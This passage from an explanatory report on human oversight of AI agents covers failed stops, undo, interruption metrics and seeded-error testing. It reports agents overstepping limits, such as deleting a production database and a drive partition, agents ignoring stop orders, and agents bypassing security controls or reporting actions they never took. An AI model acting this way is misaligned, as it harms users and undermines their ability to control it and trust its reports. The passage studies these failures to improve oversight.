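Late or missing chances to intervene (the second row) appear in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and in only six of the other 453 (1%). In one case, a programming agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Someone who needed 20 seconds to return and understand the problem would have been about 11 seconds late, even if the stop button had worked perfectly. Limiting the agent's access would have worked better, because its access token was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to destroy production data.

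Attempts to stop an AI system also fail when the system is not autonomous. In 25 of the 42 cases, the person was involved at each step, as when the companion chatbot Replika kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. Yue's case is one of the other 17.

These counts don't measure how common each failure is. Journalists report a deleted database but usually not tickets for the wrong day, and errors nobody notices can't be counted. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from changes in the products or in what journalists report. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about prevalence.

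### How often agents exceed their instructions

Yue's agent may no longer have had the instruction it broke. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents also overstep when they still have the instruction. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions go beyond the user's permission. In one, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum but not post there.

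The agents worked in a test environment that left the forbidden actions technically possible. It also applied some pressure to overstep, through such things as messages, files or settings. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were. The researchers ran each task once with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks:

$$286 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 6{,}864\ \text{runs}$$

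Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and it was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). Agents also took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, which a user who checks only whether the task was done would miss.

In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the environment did (17.6%). Much of the overstepping will therefore continue even with defences against attackers.

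Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That overstates the result, because the tasks come from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and everyday errands may be less likely to lead agents to overstep. The test may also have missed some violations, because it counted only forbidden actions specified in advance and used tasks too short to cover instructions lost in a long run like Yue's. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on forbidden actions agreed with a human's in 97 of 100 cases.

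Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may help, but agents may also ask more often when a limit is obvious, and the study can't separate these explanations. The experiment did not test stop commands, but if agents break about one in five limits of this kind that someone has stated or implied in text, makers should not rely on text alone to stop an agent.

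### Undo

Even an enforced stop leaves the user with whatever the agent did before it took effect. If the agent takes $r$ actions a minute, the stop takes effect after $t$ minutes, and the user can reverse a share $q$ of the actions, the number that remain is

$$r \times t \times (1 - q)$$

Suppose an agent deletes 60 emails a minute and the user needs three minutes to stop it. The agent deletes 180 emails, and if the user can recover 95% of them from a trash folder, nine are permanently lost. If the user can stop the agent within 15 seconds, it deletes only 15 emails, and about one is lost. If the agent is sending emails instead, $q$ is close to zero, and all 180 or 15 remain sent.

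Delayed sending can give users time to cancel some of those messages. If a mail program holds each message for 30 seconds, a user who needs 20 seconds to return has ten left to stop it. This won't help someone who is out for the evening, and a longer delay makes the agent less useful for urgent messages. The stop command must also cancel messages waiting to go out, or they will still be sent after the agent halts.

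A trash folder gives people much longer to undo a deletion, but only if the agent uses it and cannot empty it. Wang and colleagues describe a Google Antigravity agent that was asked to clear one project's cache and instead deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. The researchers conclude that reversibility depends on what the maker permits the agent to do, and that an interface can't add it afterwards. By this reasoning, an inbox agent would be allowed to move messages to trash but not to delete them permanently.

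Some damage that can't be undone with a click can still be repaired, and an agent might help. BackBench is a benchmark of 50 computer tasks that tests how well agents recover from a harmful state. Its developers also collected 1,130 judgements in which people compared two recovery plans and tended to prefer practical, targeted repairs to comprehensive long-term ones. The developers used these judgements to train a model that picks the best of several plans, and human evaluators rated the resulting recoveries above those of an ordinary agent. That is encouraging for tasks such as restoring a muddled folder, but a user whose agent has just ignored three orders may not want it to attempt the repair.

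Mistakes are much harder to repair when they affect someone else. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place.

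## Measuring intervention in agents already in use

People know about Summer Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw because she posted about them. Most interventions are recorded only in the maker's logs, and an error that nobody notices may not stand out even there. A maker who wants to know whether users catch errors in time must therefore choose what to measure, and the easiest measure is how often people interrupt.

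### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience with it. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

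Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the higher rate is good news, because it reflects active monitoring by people who no longer approve each action but have learned when to intervene.

Anthropic gives two other explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also push new users towards approving actions, so part of the change may come from the product's design.

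A different mix of users could produce the same pattern. People who stay for 750 sessions may have interrupted more from the start. The work also changed between their tenth session and their 750th. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

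Longer turns could raise the rate too. In the same study, a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Suppose that everyone has a 1% chance of interrupting at each action. The chance of an interruption during a turn is then

$$1 - 0.99^{5} \approx 4.9\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11.4\%$$

The rate per turn more than doubles, although nobody is watching more closely. In that study, "expert" means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone with many sessions, so the result doesn't explain Anthropic's figures. But it shows why a maker should also report interruptions per action.

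Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, a category that mixes the agent's errors with facts the user had forgotten to mention. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

A falling intervention rate can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

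*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison, based on almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over the months of the study. The study does not sort users by experience, so it can't confirm or contradict the rise that Anthropic saw. It conflicts with another Anthropic finding, that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, because Claude asked in only about 3% of turns.

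Interruptions also made up only a small share of users' objections. After roughly 46% of prompts, users responded to the finished turn with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed, which was about ten times as common as an interruption. Objecting after the turn is usually early enough for code, but if a shopping agent has already paid, the user has to ask for a refund.

### What a 9% intervention rate can hide

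The intervention rate gives little information by itself. Suppose people use a shopping agent for 10,000 runs, and 200 of them contain a harmful error. Users stop 900 runs, including 60 of those 200, and they stop 40 of the 60 in time.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 900 of 10,000 runs | 9% |
| Hit rate | 60 of 200 harmful runs | 30% |
| Effective intervention rate | 40 of 200 harmful runs | 20% |
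| False-stop rate | 840 of 9,800 harmless runs | 8.6% |
| Stops that hit a harmless run | 840 of 900 stops | 93% |

Suppose users of a second agent also stop 900 of 10,000 runs, but 180 of the stopped runs are harmful and 160 of those are stopped in time. The intervention rate is again 9%, but the hit rate is 90% and the effective rate is 80%. A maker who looked only at the intervention rate, in the first row of the table, could not tell the two agents apart.

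The last row looks worse than it is. Most stops are false alarms because errors are rare, as with auto mode's checker, and even in the second group 80% of stops hit harmless runs. Some of the 840 stops were also sensible, because the user had changed their mind about the purchase. The first agent's users also did better than chance, since stopping 900 runs at random would have hit about 18 harmful ones instead of 60.

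To fill in the other rows, the maker has to find the 140 harmful errors among the 9,100 runs that nobody stopped. Collecting complaints and ratings is much cheaper than reviewing those runs, so it is worth asking whether they would be enough to find the errors.

### Failures that nobody complains about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents let down the people who delegate to them. They then asked 73 experienced users to each rate descriptions of five kinds of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice.

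People tended to judge the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the 23 kinds. Failures judged both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting actions that the agent never took.

These are opinions rather than measurements of how noticeable the failures are, and only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. People may also judge a failure to be worse because it is hidden. But users can't complain about a failure they don't notice, so if these opinions are roughly right, complaints undercount the most serious failures. Suppose agents get stuck in 100 runs and bypass a security control in another 100. If users notice 80 of the first and 20 of the second, and one in ten of those who notice complains, the maker receives eight complaints about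 agents getting stuck and only two about the more serious security failure.

Memory distorts the count further. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example of a failure at the start, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure had experienced it. How often Reddit users reported a failure was also unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

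It also matters which users complain. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request. Otherwise it is invisible, and the user may even thank the AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applied this distinction to users with different levels of AI skill. The last two columns follow from the first two by multiplication.

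| Users | Failure rate | Share of failures that were invisible | Visible failure rate | Invisible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least fluent | 24% | 85.6% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Highly fluent | 64% | 22.1% | 49.9% | 14.1% |

Invisible failures were more common among the least fluent users, but a maker who relied on visible reactions would conclude that the fluent users had about fourteen times as much trouble. Some of the difference in the overall rates may be an artefact, since a reviewer can spot a failure more easily when the user has pointed it out. If so, complaints are an even worse guide to what happens to beginners.

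### Why trust ratings are not enough

A maker can also ask people how much they trust the agent or how satisfied they are, but someone who hasn't yet noticed that the agent bought tickets for the wrong day will probably give the purchase the top rating.

How much people trust an AI is also a poor proxy for how they use it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, to each judge seven AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from zero to four and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or hand over the task completely.

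When a person's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of them choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times greater. But in 79.3% of the cases where trust was high (three or four), people still wanted to check the answer or do without the AI. At a rating of three, people chose to reject the AI 26 times, check its answer 109 times and delegate fully 18 times, so a maker could infer little about a person's plans from the rating alone.

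People also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust showed no similar rise. They may have been learning or getting tired, but the study does not show which. A maker who tracked only trust would have missed this change in willingness to delegate.

Even these choices were only intentions, since nobody handed over a real task and their choices had no consequences. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording how much of a task people hand over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong, but they have not yet tried this. It is the right kind of record, but it would still need labels showing which runs contained errors, because a user who never takes back control may have had an agent that made no mistakes.

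Self-ratings can be of some use. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough in the task where they caught it, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more thoroughly than people who gave low ones. A maker might learn something when a user's rating drops, but should not use such ratings to compare users or the designs they were given.

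### A measurement plan

A maker who wants the numbers in the invented example could collect them as follows.

1. **Define which actions warrant intervention.** Reviewers need a written rule, such as "the date, quantity or recipient differs from the request", and should apply it before they see what the user did. Otherwise, they may take a stop as proof of an error and silence as proof that all was well. Changes of mind need a separate label. If a run contains two errors and the user catches one, reviewers should record a hit and a miss.

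2. **Sample and label runs, including those that nobody stopped.** Suppose reviewers in the invented example check all 900 stopped runs and a random 500 of the other 9,100. They would expect to find about eight missed errors. With so few, the true number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 280, which puts the hit rate between about 17% and 45%. Sampling more heavily from runs with payments or deletions would help, as long as the maker corrects for it afterwards. Software can label more runs than people can, but it has its own blind spots. The classifier that Mittal and colleagues used on Reddit posts was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but missed about a third of them. If a classifier misses the same plausible errors that users miss, the hit rate will look too high.

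3. **Log what the user could see, and when.** Gaube and colleagues list poor interfaces and too little time on screen among the things that stop an overseer from detecting a sign of trouble. The log should therefore show when the word "Sunday" first appeared, whether that window was in view, and when any prompt arrived. Without this, the maker can't tell a user who overlooked the word from one who never had it on the screen. Such logs contain private purchases and messages, so users need to know about them and the maker should delete them promptly. Privacy also has a price in accuracy. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude classify the sessions and could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

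4. **Time the margin before harm.** This is the time between the moment the stop takes effect and the moment the harm can no longer be prevented:

$$\text{margin} = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{stop takes effect}}$$

If the agent pays at 14:03:20 and halts at 14:03:35, the margin is −15 seconds, even if the user pressed the button at 14:03:18. The maker should look at the whole spread of margins, because an average would hide the slow users, as it does in driving. Late stops have different causes. Wang and colleagues distinguish agents that act faster than anyone could react from agents that never pause for approval before a consequential action. A delay before the agent acts might solve the first problem, but the second needs a checkpoint where the user approves the action.

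5. **Randomise designs.** If users choose between two kinds of prompt, the careful ones may prefer one of them, and the maker will credit the prompt with their care. Random assignment avoids this. It should assign each person to one design for the whole test, since habits formed with one prompt can affect how people answer another.

6. **Follow the same users for weeks.** As the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues showed, a prompt that works at first can lose much of its effect within weeks. Following individuals also shows whether people change with experience or whether the careless ones simply leave. The maker should record who quits and who switches the prompts off.

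It is best to report the resulting numbers separately, because a single score can reward the wrong behavior. The CowCorpus timing formula, for example, gives a high score to a model that never asks the user anything.

### Planting errors, as airports do

Real errors may be too rare for this plan to produce an answer quickly. Airport security has the same difficulty, since screeners hardly ever see a bomb. Many airports therefore test screeners with fake threats, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, then learns that the threat was fake. The software records the result, and at many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass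 a test before they can work again.

Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats. An agent's maker could use the same method with seeded errors, which are harmless mistakes placed in a task to see whether the user catches them. For example, the order summary might show Sunday while the actual basket contains tickets for Saturday.

The 88% may not apply to real threats, because some of the test images are easy to recognise as tests. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that about 34% looked wrong. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Images looked wrong 65% of the time when software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of the time when it had used a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws are not practising how to find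 real threats.

Inconsistent displays can also reveal that an agent's error was seeded. If the summary shows Sunday but the step log shows Saturday, an attentive user will find a contradiction that a real mistake would not have produced. The safest way to get realistic seeds is to take them from the maker's record of past errors and alter every display to match.

#### Rare errors are easier to miss

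Testing also has to allow for how rare real errors are. Wolfe and colleagues found that people become much more likely to miss a target as it becomes rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets appear in 2% of images rather than 50%. They also inspect fewer objects before deciding that an image is safe.

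The effect persists even when people have to wait before answering or are shown which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. A laboratory test in which half of the agent's answers are wrong will therefore tend to overstate how well people catch errors.

Planted tests can help, but they also change the behavior they measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among L-shaped distractors, with a T in only 10% of the displays. One group also worked through a version with 50 extra displays scattered among the 250 ordinary ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. In that version, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. The extra displays had raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment indicated that how common the Ts seemed mattered more than the feedback.

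So users who receive seeded errors may become better at catching real ones, and their hit rate would then overstate how well other users do. A maker can check this by giving some users no seeded errors and comparing how many real errors each group catches. The benefit is also narrow. When the students had to find two different letters, they improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the tests. A user who has seen several wrong dates may check dates more carefully and still miss a booking at the wrong branch of the museum.

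#### Consent, harmlessness and sample size

Airport screeners accept planted threats as part of the job, but someone buying tickets at home has not agreed to such tests. The maker should ask for permission in advance and explain that harmless test errors will occasionally appear, without saying when. The testers in Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment had an even vaguer warning. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, and the warning may make them more alert, so the maker should treat their hit rate as an optimistic estimate.

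A seeded error should exist only on the screen. If a user who asked for Saturday tickets approves the Sunday ones shown in a test, the agent should still buy the Saturday tickets and immediately explain the test. If the user stops the purchase, the agent should explain just as quickly and offer a button to continue. Otherwise the user could spend ten minutes trying to fix a mistake that never happened, or lose the last two tickets while doing so. Explaining every test quickly also prevents the worse outcome of a user dismissing a real error as another test. Even with these precautions, some tasks are unsuitable for seeded errors. For example, a test should not show users an alarming message to their doctor.

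Measuring intervention takes more errors than most makers might expect. To measure a hit rate of 30% to within five percentage points, a maker needs about 320 errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt raises the hit rate from 30% to 40%, it needs about 356 errors per design, which means 356 users per design if each sees one seeded error. Showing each user several errors would reduce the number of users needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's responses tend to be similar.

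Without seeding, reviewers would have to label about 17,800 runs for each design if 2% of runs had harmful errors, as in the invented example. If the agent improved until only one run in 1,000 had a harmful error, they would have to label 356,000.
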